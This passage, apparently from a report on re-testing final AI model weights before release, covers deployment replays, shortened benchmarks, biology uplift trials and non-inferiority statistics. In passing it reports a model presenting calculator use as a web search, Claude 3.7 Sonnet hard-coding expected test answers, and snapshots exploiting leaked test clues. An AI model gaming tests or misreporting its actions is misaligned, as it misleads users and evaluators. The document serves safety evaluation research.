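Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked such estimates against the models' behavior after release. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. The typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When the true rate changed by at least that much, replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

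The replays also greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the replays did no better than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. They were more useful for behaviors that changed substantially.

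Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, not to changes in what users asked. This is encouraging for a re-test because both snapshots can answer the same chats in the same replay software. Many errors should then affect both snapshots about equally, so the difference between their measured rates should be fairly accurate even if neither rate is. But if the software prevents a behavior from appearing, the re-test will miss it in both snapshots.

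Coding agents are harder to replay because they edit files and call outside services. An untested model doing that on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent, so OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' responses. For GPT-5.5, a model shown one real and one replayed session identified the real one only 52.5% of the time.

Replays need large samples to find rare problems. Across 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI found 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the same rates, a sample of 5,000 would give about three and seven, too few for a reliable comparison. Milder problems appeared in 13.6% and 19.5% of tasks, respectively, a difference that would be obvious in a sample that size. A short replay is therefore best at detecting common, mild changes. Even OpenAI's largest samples can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

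Outside testers don't have private chats to replay, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the replays picked the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) presents this approach as a way for governments and independent researchers to test models under realistic conditions. Public replays are a weak basis for a re-test, where the differences may be much smaller than those between two product generations.

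### Making a long test shorter

Some benchmarks have thousands of questions, many of which add little. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, helps to find the useful ones. In a common version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The information a question gives about ability is a² × P × (1 − P), which is greatest when P, the model's chance of answering correctly, is 50%. At 95%, the question gives about a fifth as much information. Tests on which the model scores near zero or full marks are therefore poor at detecting change.

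A developer can estimate a and b from many earlier models' answers, then keep a small set of informative questions and use them to predict the full score. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo et al., 2024) did this with 100 questions and estimated scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test of about 14,000 questions, to within about 2 percentage points on average. *metabench* (Kipnis et al., 2025) reduced six benchmarks to less than 3% of their combined size and estimated the full score on each with an average error of just over one point.

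These methods estimate an overall score, but a re-test often also needs to detect changes in individual skills. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions spread evenly over 20 skills, and late training raises the model's score on one dangerous skill from 30% to 70%. The overall score rises by only 2 points, about the size of the error in *tinyBenchmarks*. A 100-question version would have about five questions on that skill, and the model would get three or four right instead of one or two, a difference that could easily be chance.

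A question that every earlier model failed will probably be dropped from the short suite, because it gives almost no information about those models. But it may be the first question to show that a new model has learned something dangerous. A developer should keep some of these questions, and should choose questions and report scores separately for each important skill. Most of the biology sets above are small enough to run in full.

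Agent tasks are a better place to save time, though the choice of tasks changes what the test measures. OpenAI's Lite version of PostTrainBench halves the original ten-hour limit. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 on 30 MLE-Bench competitions, all from the subset that took less than ten hours and had less than 50 gigabytes of data. This selection makes the test practical but leaves out the longest projects, where a gain in persistence would matter most.

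### Saturation, leaks and changing graders

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish them. Saturation is a bigger problem for capability tests than for refusal tests. Developers re-test mainly to detect rises in dangerous ability, and a model that already scores 100% on ExploitBench can't score higher. They also re-test to detect falls in resistance to attack, which can still be measured when the original score is near the maximum. Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts to override its developer's instructions in one test, so a drop to 95% would be clear. Easy prompts can still fail to reveal a smaller weakening, which is why OpenAI replaced its older jailbreak benchmark with harder, multi-turn attacks.

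Leaked answers can inflate a score or push it to the ceiling. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then completed the attack using a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI built another version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. The test software can also leak answers. In a protein test with one correct answer among five candidates, some snapshots inferred from a label containing "single_true" that only one was correct. If two snapshots share the same leak, the comparison between them may still be valid, but if only the later one has seen the answers or learned to spot the clue, its gain will look like new ability.

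Graders change too, especially when they are models. OpenAI warns that scores in different system cards generally aren't comparable, because its policies, graders and prompts keep changing. Even a stable grader can be wrong. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for avoiding hateful content, down from GPT-5.4's 0.943, but someone had to read the answers to discover that the drop came from requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policy allows.

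For a re-test, the developer should save all the reference snapshot's answers and grade them again with the same grader it uses for the final weights. This adds little work, because the reference snapshot doesn't have to repeat the tasks. A person should then read a sample of the answers that produced any large change.

### A ready-made suite for outsiders

In March 2026, Parv Mahajan and a co-author proposed that an existing organisation assign one to three people to test major public releases that lack a substantial system card. Their post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, recommends software that can start a whole suite as soon as a model comes out and produce a public report. The first version might contain only ABC-Bench, SecureBio's virology test, Petri and EVM-Bench, which tests attacks on blockchain programs.

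The idea came from a mistake in which they spent $6,000 running LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper GPT-5.2 Thinking. The Pro version did noticeably better, and they could find no system card for it. They later corrected the post to say that Pro models were probably the standard models with more computing power for each answer. OpenAI says this is true of GPT-5.5 Pro and generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as good evidence of the Pro version's safety. But GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.3% on a biochemistry test, compared with 32.3% for GPT-5.5.

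An outside team can test exactly what the public receives, but it can't run a full confirmatory re-test because it has no reference snapshot and usually no helpful-only variant, and filters may block its questions. An evaluator with early access is better placed to run one. SecureBio tested two snapshots of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, two weeks before the system card appeared. Because the snapshots differed slightly from the released model, SecureBio planned to repeat its evaluations on the released version and report any differences.

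### A sample suite

The suite below is for a hypothetical model about as capable as Astra. The times are rough estimates that assume enough machines to run the tasks in parallel. The biology, hacking and research tests use helpful-only variants of both snapshots, and the remaining tests use the standard versions without outer filters.

| Test | Number of items | Time | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
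| Virology troubleshooting | 322 questions, 4 runs each | 1 hour | Check knowledge, which should change little |
| ABC-Bench | 3 kinds of task, 20 runs each | 3 hours | Detect gains in biology work with tools |
| Attacks on recently disclosed flaws | 40 flaws, 5 runs each | 6 hours | Detect gains in hacking |
| Research debugging | 40 bugs, 3 runs each | 3 hours | Detect gains in AI research |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 12 tasks, 3 runs each | 5 hours | Detect gains in training other models |
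| Harmful requests and jailbreaks | 2,000 fixed prompts | 1 hour | Detect weaker refusals |
| Harmless requests on sensitive subjects | 1,000 fixed prompts | 1 hour | Detect excessive refusals |
| Behavior scenarios | 50 scenarios, 20 runs each | 4 hours | Detect deception and ignored limits |
| Replayed chats | 100,000 chats | 6 hours | Find changes that no other test covers |

If all the tests run at once, the suite takes about six hours, plus time for people to read the answers that the graders flag. PostTrainBench Lite alone could use 180 chip-hours, so a developer with fewer machines might drop it and rely on the debugging tasks. The replay should find about ten examples of a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 replies, but will probably miss a behavior that occurs once in a million.

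The developer should run the whole suite twice on the reference snapshot while training continues. The weights are identical in both runs, so any difference between the scores is noise. A test whose score moves by five points between runs can't reliably detect a five-point change in the final weights, so it needs more items, more runs or a replacement.

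## Automated tests that stand in for human studies

Developers can test the final weights on virology questions in an hour, but they can't quickly repeat a trial in which people spend days working with the model. So they usually use automated scores to argue that the results of a human study on an earlier snapshot still hold. Anthropic published the clearest example when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025.

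According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the company tested six snapshots: an early one with minimal post-training, two helpful-only variants, two release candidates and the final release. It generally repeated every evaluation on each snapshot and gave priority to the later ones. Some snapshots did better on weapons tests and others on hacking or autonomous work, so Anthropic gave its chief executive, board and other decision-makers the highest score any snapshot reached. This is cautious because an unusually low score from the final weights can't hide what another snapshot could do. It only helps with tests run on several snapshots, though, and Anthropic did not repeat its human uplift trials on the final weights.

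In those trials, participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

| Participants | Internet only | With Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Outside participants from the company Sepal | 24% ± 9 | 50% ± 21 |
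| Anthropic employees | 27% ± 9 | 57% ± 20 |

People with the model scored about 2.1 times as high as people without it. Anthropic had decided that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Nobody in either group produced a convincing plan without critical failures.

Anthropic checked that the final weights' scores on all the automated evaluations fell "within the distribution" of the earlier snapshot's scores, to see whether this result also applied to the released model. The next section covers what that phrase should mean statistically.

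### The inference and its hidden assumption

Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. People who used the earlier snapshot scored about 2.1 times as high as people who did not.
2. The earlier snapshot and the final weights got similar scores on automated tests.
3. The two versions therefore have similar abilities.
4. Versions with similar abilities give people similar help.
5. The final weights would therefore also give uplift of about 2.1 times, which is below the limit of 2.8.

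Anthropic measured the first two steps and inferred the rest. The inference is valid only if anything that changes how much a model helps people also changes its automated scores. Suppose late training taught the model to explain a procedure more clearly to beginners without teaching it any new biology. People might get much more help from it while its scores on multiple-choice questions stayed the same.

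For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the assumption only had to be roughly right. To reach an uplift of 2.8 times, the average score with the model would have needed to rise from 50% to 67% among the outside participants and from 57% to 76% among employees. Late training on the same base model would probably not cause a jump that large without some sign of it in the automated scores. The same check would be much less reassuring for a model with a measured uplift of 2.7 times, because there would be almost no room for error.

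The comparison also depended on which automated tests still left room for higher scores. Anthropic considered its selection from LAB-Bench saturated, but a set of long virology tasks was more useful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7% on those tasks. Anthropic would rule out dangerous ability below 50% and assume it above 80%. Refusals could also make the comparison less clear, because the trial participants used a model without safeguards and the released model had them.

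### Which snapshots Anthropic's 2026 trials used

Anthropic used the same argument in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners. Because red-teaming and uplift trials take longer, Anthropic ran them on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot. It chose that snapshot using automated scores and its own knowledge of how the snapshots differed. It then said that comparisons of automated scores made it confident that the snapshot's dangerous capabilities were comparable to the released model's, but did not say how close the scores had to be.

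Anthropic made no such comparison for Mythos 5, whose trials also used an earlier helpful-only version. The trials left without this check were substantial. In one, five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models, tried to construct catastrophic scenarios. In another, seven chemists worked with the model and three worked without it. The crop-defence exercise, which did use the final weights, gave six biologists and their language-model experts 16 hours, so a small human study can be done before a launch.

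Automated scores have also become less useful for linking one model snapshot to another. The LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* complains that Anthropic's evaluations for its highest thresholds have drifted from formal tests towards "vibe checks" because its models keep saturating the tests. Anthropic now puts more weight on red-teaming, uplift trials and tabletop exercises. That is reasonable for judging how dangerous a model is, but it leaves fewer useful automated scores.

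### Predicting uplift and detecting a change

Medical researchers face a similar problem. A trial of a new drug might take years to show whether patients have fewer strokes, so researchers may instead measure a substitute, called a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure. A surrogate works only if changes in it go along with changes in the outcome that matters. For example, a drug could lower blood pressure and still cause strokes in some other way.

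An automated test can stand in for a human study in two ways. A developer might use the score to predict the size of the uplift, for example by assuming that a model scoring above virologists on a test would make a beginner nearly as capable as a virologist. Or it might compare scores only to check whether two snapshots of the same model would help people about equally.

A confirmatory re-test needs only to detect a change, so an automated test can be useful even if its scores are consistently too high. But it may miss changes in how well a model teaches or explains if they don't affect the score.

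### What the trials found

The evidence on size comes from studies that gave people real tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, early 2026) reports a study in which the data company Scale AI and SecureBio gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background worked on written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between internet access alone and internet access plus several leading models. The other 47 had science and programming experience, and each typically did one coding task under one of the two conditions.

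Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. On SecureBio's virology test, novices scored 27.7% with the models and 5.1% without them. Experts who used the internet but no AI scored 22.2%.

The models' own scores poorly predicted how well people did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%, about half as much. On a test about human pathogens, novices using models scored 41.3%, almost exactly the models' own average. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, novices using models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%, though a few participants had found some of the questions online.

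On one set of long virology tasks, people with models did slightly worse than people without them, 53.4% against 58.2%. Everyone had received the key published paper, which probably left less for the models to add. Part of the instructions was also missing by mistake, which makes the result weaker evidence. Even so, it shows that uplift depends on what people could do without the model, which a test of the model alone can't measure.

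All of this took place on computers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such help carries over to physical work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave half of them access to leading models as well as the internet. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants tried five tasks, including using a pipette, growing cells and producing a harmless virus. They had no instructor and had to work out which materials they needed.

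Hong and colleagues had chosen models that scored well on biology tests, yet only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The models may have helped with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, and they finished about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

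That range runs from a slight hindrance to substantial help, so the trial does not show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish the core tasks. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants also gained access to GPT-5 and then Claude Opus 4.1 in the final weeks, so the result describes a changing set of products. A developer that wants to apply a trial's findings to later weights should use the same snapshot throughout the trial.

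An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory was far too small to settle the question. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to insert a piece of DNA into bacteria and make the bacteria produce a protein. Five used OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five used only the internet. Three people with o1 completed the whole task on the first attempt, as did one person without it. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the pilot doesn't measure what people could do alone. Its observations of how participants used the model are more useful.

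### Why test scores and laboratory results diverge

Laboratory work requires skills that are hard to put into words, such as keeping cells free of contamination and recognising by eye whether they are healthy. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show a technique rather than just describe it.

Experts also write the test questions, and they know the right terms and include the relevant facts. A beginner may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer. In the same trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although SecureBio's virology test partly tests the ability to interpret images. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so more use alone would not have closed the gap.

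The molecular cloning task required participants to choose the right DNA fragments and chemicals, and the models often suggested the wrong ones. Participants with access to models submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to request the correct ones.

Long procedures magnify small errors too. If a procedure has ten steps and all of them must work, someone who gets each step right 90% of the time will finish on 35% of attempts, and someone who gets each right 95% of the time will finish on 60%. A model can therefore give good advice on most steps even though almost no one finishes, as happened in the eight-week trial. A gain of five points per step, small enough for a short test to miss, could also greatly increase the number of people who finish.

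How much the gap matters depends on who would carry out the work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, concludes from the two 2026 studies that AI is lowering the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. It points out that a beginner could design an experiment with AI and have trained staff or a robotic laboratory perform it. Most of the physical barriers would then disappear, and written tests would be a much better guide to the danger.

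### Can the scores detect a change?

Together, these studies are strong evidence against using a test score to predict how much a model would help someone in a laboratory. They are weaker evidence against using scores to compare two snapshots, because many of the reasons that scores differ from laboratory results apply equally to both. For example, neither snapshot can hold a pipette or show a beginner what healthy cells look like. If the snapshots share a base model and answer biology questions equally well, the simplest assumption is that they would help people about equally.

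None of these studies directly tested that expectation by giving two snapshots of one model to two similar groups of people. The closest comparison comes from Anthropic's trials of different models, in which PhD biologists had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained.

| Model | Participants | Average critical failures |
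|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

People did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5. That may be due to chance, or to the Opus 4.5 group being able to spread the work over four days instead of three. Groups this small can't reliably rank two releases, so they are unlikely to distinguish two snapshots of one model. In cell culture, the gap between people with and without models was 13.5 points. A trial would need about 200 people per snapshot to have an 80% chance of detecting even a gap that large between two snapshots.

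Automated scores don't always move in the same direction as uplift. Mythos Preview was worse than Opus 4.6 at designing DNA to evade order screening, but people who used it wrote better protocols. The two tasks need different skills, so relying on one stand-in test is risky.

Some features of a model could also change uplift without affecting its scores. Participants in the study by Romero-Severson and colleagues said that o1's answers contained too much detail, which slowed their work. In early tests with a version of ChatGPT that used voice and video, the model repeatedly told people to press a red button that their equipment did not have. Red-teamers who tested Mythos Preview found that it tended to elaborate on a user's flawed idea instead of challenging it. Post-training can change how long a model's answers are and how readily it disagrees, and a multiple-choice test would probably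 not detect either change.

Automated tests are reasonably good at detecting changes in a model's knowledge and tool use, but poor at detecting changes in how well it works with a person. A clear rise in scores is a good reason to repeat the human study. Unchanged scores are weaker evidence that uplift has stayed the same, but a developer can strengthen that evidence by making the automated test more like the original study.

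### Bringing the stand-in closer to the study

The developer can give the model the same task that the participants had. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which wrote five virology protocols on its own using software tools. Those protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, close to the 4.3 for people using the model. One close match doesn't prove that the two figures would change together, and the Scale AI and SecureBio study shows that a model and its users can perform very differently. Still, running the same task on the reference snapshot and the final weights would test much more of the relevant work than a quiz.

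If a developer keeps the conversations from its uplift trial, an automated test can also send the beginners' questions to the final weights and compare the new answers with the old ones. This would show whether the model had become clearer or more willing to correct a mistake. The comparison is less reliable late in a conversation, because participants would have asked different questions if they had received different answers.

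Both methods produce long written answers, which experts might need days to grade. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, has tried to automate the grading. For *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (2025), Persaud, Lee and colleagues asked 11 models to answer biology questions and write instructions for common laboratory techniques. A language model then graded the answers against experts' rubrics. In preliminary checks it did as well as human experts, though the researchers wanted a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions.

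In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a second RAND team (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) later compared five ways of building such a grader. They used four sets of expert-graded answers, including 48 from the earlier biology project. The simplest method, which puts the whole rubric into one prompt, worked best. It reduced average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with standard automated graders, and in several cases it matched or beat non-experts at less than a thousandth of the cost.

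The people in that last comparison were not experts, and there were only three for the biology questions. All 48 biology answers came from Mistral-7B, a small model whose mistakes are probably easier to spot than those of a leading model in 2026. Dev and colleagues advise checking a grader against subject experts before using it. Even a grader that agrees perfectly with experts judges whether an answer is correct, not whether a beginner could follow it.

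Using the same grader for both snapshots cancels out any inflation that raises both scores equally, but not a tendency to score long answers higher, which Dev and colleagues list among the known biases of automated graders. If late training made the model wordier, its score could rise even though people found it harder to use.

### Epoch AI's doubts and SecureBio's defence

Writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biology tests of eight AI developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They argue that a low score is reassuring but a high one is ambiguous, because the tests leave out much of the real work. In ProtocolQA, for example, models must find errors deliberately added to a published protocol, whereas a real attacker could look up the correct version. Most tests also do not cover hands-on skill or the difficulty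 of getting a laboratory.

Uplift trials done on paper also have problems. In Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4, people without the model scored 25%, so the threshold of five times that score would be 125%. Ho and Berg couldn't tell whether such a score was possible, because Anthropic had not published the scoring range. They still thought Anthropic was largely right to strengthen its safeguards for that model, since the evidence could not rule out serious danger. They suggested regular physical trials, perhaps every six months, but warned that even these could overestimate or underestimate the risk.

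SecureBio builds many of these tests, so it has a stake in their reputation. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* nonetheless accepts most of these criticisms and agrees that large laboratory trials give stronger evidence. It defends the tests largely on cost and speed. A good uplift trial costs millions of dollars, researchers might manage one a year, and developers may have released another generation of models by the time it ends. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run on each new model.

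SecureBio proposes running a few large human trials, recording in detail where the models helped or misled people, and finding automated tasks that reproduce those successes and failures. It calls these tasks "correlates of uplift", after the immune measurements that vaccine researchers use to estimate protection. Researchers would then check whether the difference between two models in the trial matched the difference in their scores on the automated tasks. A confirmatory re-test needs this evidence, but SecureBio's work is still a proposal and has no results yet.

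The two sides agree that low scores are more informative than high ones, but leading models now do well on many of these tests. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real danger, so those tasks are the best candidates to stand in for human studies. SecureBio also warns that wrongly declaring a model safe is far worse than a false alarm, which is a good reason to repeat a human study even when the automated evidence of a change is uncertain.

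### Stand-ins for other slow studies

Expert red-teaming is harder to replace than an uplift trial, because experts look for problems that nobody has written a test for. More than a dozen specialists questioned Mythos Preview about biological and chemical weapons and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median biology rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. A developer can replay the experts' saved questions on the final weights and grade the answers on the same scale. This will show whether a known weakness has disappeared, but it won't reveal a new danger that would have led an expert to ask different questions.

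Models can persuade through text alone, so testing persuasion needs no laboratory, but it does need people, because only they can show whether they have changed their minds. Anthropic has an automated test of a related ability, in which a model tries to run an online influence campaign. Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was still well below the level needed to run one alone, and that the fully trained model refused. A re-test would therefore need helpful-only variants of both snapshots. Even then, the test measures how well a model organises a campaign, so it could miss a change in how convincing the model's arguments are.

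Trials of developer productivity measure how much faster programmers work with a model. They matter because faster AI research is one of the dangers that companies track. The usual stand-in for these trials is a set of programming tasks that software can check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 23% of the hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, which was below Anthropic's warning level of 50%. Hong and colleagues note that human trials in software, education and political persuasion have often contradicted what benchmarks suggested.

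Code that passes automated tests isn't always useful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that simply returned the answers the tests expected. An automated grader might have counted this as a success, but a programmer would have had to redo the work. Anthropic's user testing missed the behavior because it was rare in normal use, but automated monitoring of the training runs caught it. A re-test should therefore check how the model passed as well as how often.

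| Slow study | Best stand-in | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Biology uplift trial | The trial's own task, done by the model alone and graded with the same rubric, plus difficult virology and laboratory questions | Misses changes in how well the model helps a beginner, and does not test hands-on skill |
| Expert red-teaming | The experts' saved questions, with an automated grader that experts have checked | Finds changes in known problems but not new kinds of danger |
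| Persuasion study | An automated influence-campaign test on helpful-only variants of both snapshots | Measures the ability to run a campaign, not whether people change their minds |
| Developer productivity trial | Long programming and debugging tasks with hidden tests, plus a review of some passing solutions | Leaves out the time people spend giving instructions, checking code and fixing it |

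## Deciding whether the final weights have changed

Two snapshots almost never get exactly the same score, even if nothing important has changed between them. The developer has to decide whether the difference in scores is small enough for the full evaluation's findings to apply to the later snapshot.

In an invented hacking test with 400 tasks, the reference snapshot solves 62% and the final weights solve 65%. Before seeing the scores, the developer set a margin of 5 points, above which a rise would call for further testing. (The next section covers how to choose the margin.) The measured rise of 3 points is within the margin, but the true rise could be larger, because the 400 tasks are only a sample of the hacking a model might attempt and either snapshot might solve a slightly different set if it tried again. The developer needs to know how much larger the true rise could be.

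### Comparing the snapshots item by item

Both snapshots attempted the same 400 tasks, so the developer can compare them one task at a time:

| | Final weights succeed | Final weights fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference succeeds** | 218 | 30 |
| **Reference fails** | 42 | 110 |

The snapshots got the same result on 328 tasks, so the whole difference comes from the other 72. Score each task +1 if only the final weights solved it, −1 if only the reference snapshot did, and 0 otherwise. The average is (42 − 30) / 400 = 0.03, the 3-point rise. The uncertainty in that average, called the standard error, follows from how much the task scores vary:

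variance = (42 + 30) / 400 − 0.03² = 0.179

paired standard error = √(0.179 / 400) = 0.021, or 2.1 points

If the developer had only the two percentages, it would have to treat them as results from separate sets of tasks:

unpaired standard error = √(0.62 × 0.38 / 400 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 400) = 0.034, or 3.4 points

The paired figure is smaller because a hard task is usually hard for both snapshots, and subtracting one result from the other cancels out that shared difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this question-by-question comparison for language models in general. It requires no extra testing, but the developer must save the result of every task.

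A standard significance test divides the difference by its standard error, which gives 3 / 2.1, or about 1.4. This is well below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. McNemar's exact test treats the 72 tasks as coin tosses. If the snapshots were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 42 to 30 would occur about 20% of the time.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that the model has not changed, and rejects it only if there is strong evidence against it. That evidence may be missing because the model is the same or because the test is too small, so a non-significant result does not show that the model is unchanged.

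If the true rise were 5 points, a 400-task test like this one would miss it about a third of the time, and a 50-task test would miss it nearly nine times in ten. A developer that releases a model whenever the difference is not significant can therefore make a release more likely by testing on fewer tasks. Jerry Kaplan of Stanford points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) that a result that is "not significantly different from zero" does not show that two models are equivalent.

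A rule that blocks a release only when harm is statistically significant can let a harmful model through. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) calculate an example in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. If a developer will tolerate a 5-point drop in quality, the true drop is 20 points and the standard error is 10 points, the rule would release the model 56% of the time.

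System cards still use this kind of language. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI says that declines from earlier models "are not statistically significant" in most categories of forbidden content. The score for extremism fell from 1.000 to 0.925. The table has no margins of error, so readers can't tell how large a decline the data rule out in any category.

### Ruling out a change larger than the margin

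A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the change is at least as large as the margin unless the developer has strong evidence that it is smaller. The name comes from medicine, where researchers use such tests to show that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than an existing one. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) notes that regulators of these medical trials require researchers to fix the margin before seeing the data. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) applies the same method to prediction models.

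For a dangerous ability, the developer worries about a rise, so it calculates the largest rise that is still plausible:

upper bound = observed rise + 1.645 × standard error = 3 + 1.645 × 2.1 = about 6.5 points

The multiplier 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% bound. If the true rise were 5 points or more, the bound would fall below 5 at most 5% of the time. In the example the bound is 6.5, so the final weights fail the test, even though the observed rise is 3 points and is not statistically significant. The developer doesn't have enough evidence to rule out that the model has become 5 points better at hacking, but the result doesn't show that it has.

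In a refusal test, the developer is concerned about a fall in the score, so they subtract 1.645 standard errors instead and check that the lower bound is above −5. A score must pass both tests before the developer can conclude that it has neither risen nor fallen by more than the margin. In the hacking example, the two bounds are −0.5 and 6.5 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight decline to a worrying gain.

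A change can also be statistically significant and still pass. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) stored part of a Llama model's working memory at lower precision and ran more than 25,000 test items. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points, which would almost never happen by chance. The standard error was 0.19 points, so the plausible drop was at most about 1.1 points, far inside a 5-point margin.

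### How many items a test needs

The developer can work out in advance how large the test must be. It wants a model whose true score has not changed to pass most of the time, say 90%. (Statisticians call this chance the power of the test.) If the snapshots disagree on 18% of items, as in the example, the number needed is:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.18 / 0.05² = about 620 items

The 1.645 limits false passes to 5%, and the 1.282 limits false alarms to 10%. Without pairing, the variance rises from 0.18 to 2 × 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.47, and each snapshot needs about 1,600 items.

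With 400 items, an unchanged model would pass only about three times in four, because passing would require an observed rise of 1.5 points or less. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would quadruple the required number of items to about 2,500.

Many of the tests in the last two sections are much smaller than this. At the same rate of disagreement, a developer could reliably rule out a rise of about 7 points with the 322 virology questions, and about 12 points with the 108 ProtocolQA questions. A tighter margin requires more questions or more information from each one.

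### Running several tests at once

The final weights have to pass every test in the short suite. Suppose there are ten independent tests, each large enough to pass an unchanged model 90% of the time. An unchanged model's chance of passing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Nearly two-thirds of unchanged models would set off false alarms, and the people responsible for launches would probably learn to ignore them.

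Researchers who run many tests often make each one stricter to avoid false discoveries. Zhang, Wu and Qian explain why a release decision does not need this correction. If the final weights have become too good at hacking, they can pass the suite only by passing the hacking test. The chance of that is at most 5%, however many other tests the suite includes. Extra tests add false alarms but don't make it easier for a changed model to pass.

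They simulated this with slices, which are separate groups of items such as topics or languages. Each slice had 512 items. The developer would accept a drop of up to 2 points on any slice. In the harmful updates, one slice had dropped by 2.2 points and any others had improved.

| Rule and type of update | Released with 1 slice | With 8 slices | With 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No significant harm, harmful update | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
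| Observed drop within 2 points, harmful update | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| Non-inferiority, harmful update | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Non-inferiority, safe update | 96.0% | 69.4% | 23.9% |

The harmful slice was barely over the limit, so it was about as hard to catch as possible. Even so, the "no significant harm" rule got worse as slices were added, because the stricter correction required stronger evidence of harm to block a release. The non-inferiority rule blocked nearly all the harmful updates, but with 32 slices it also blocked three-quarters of the safe ones.

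A developer can reduce these false alarms in three ways:

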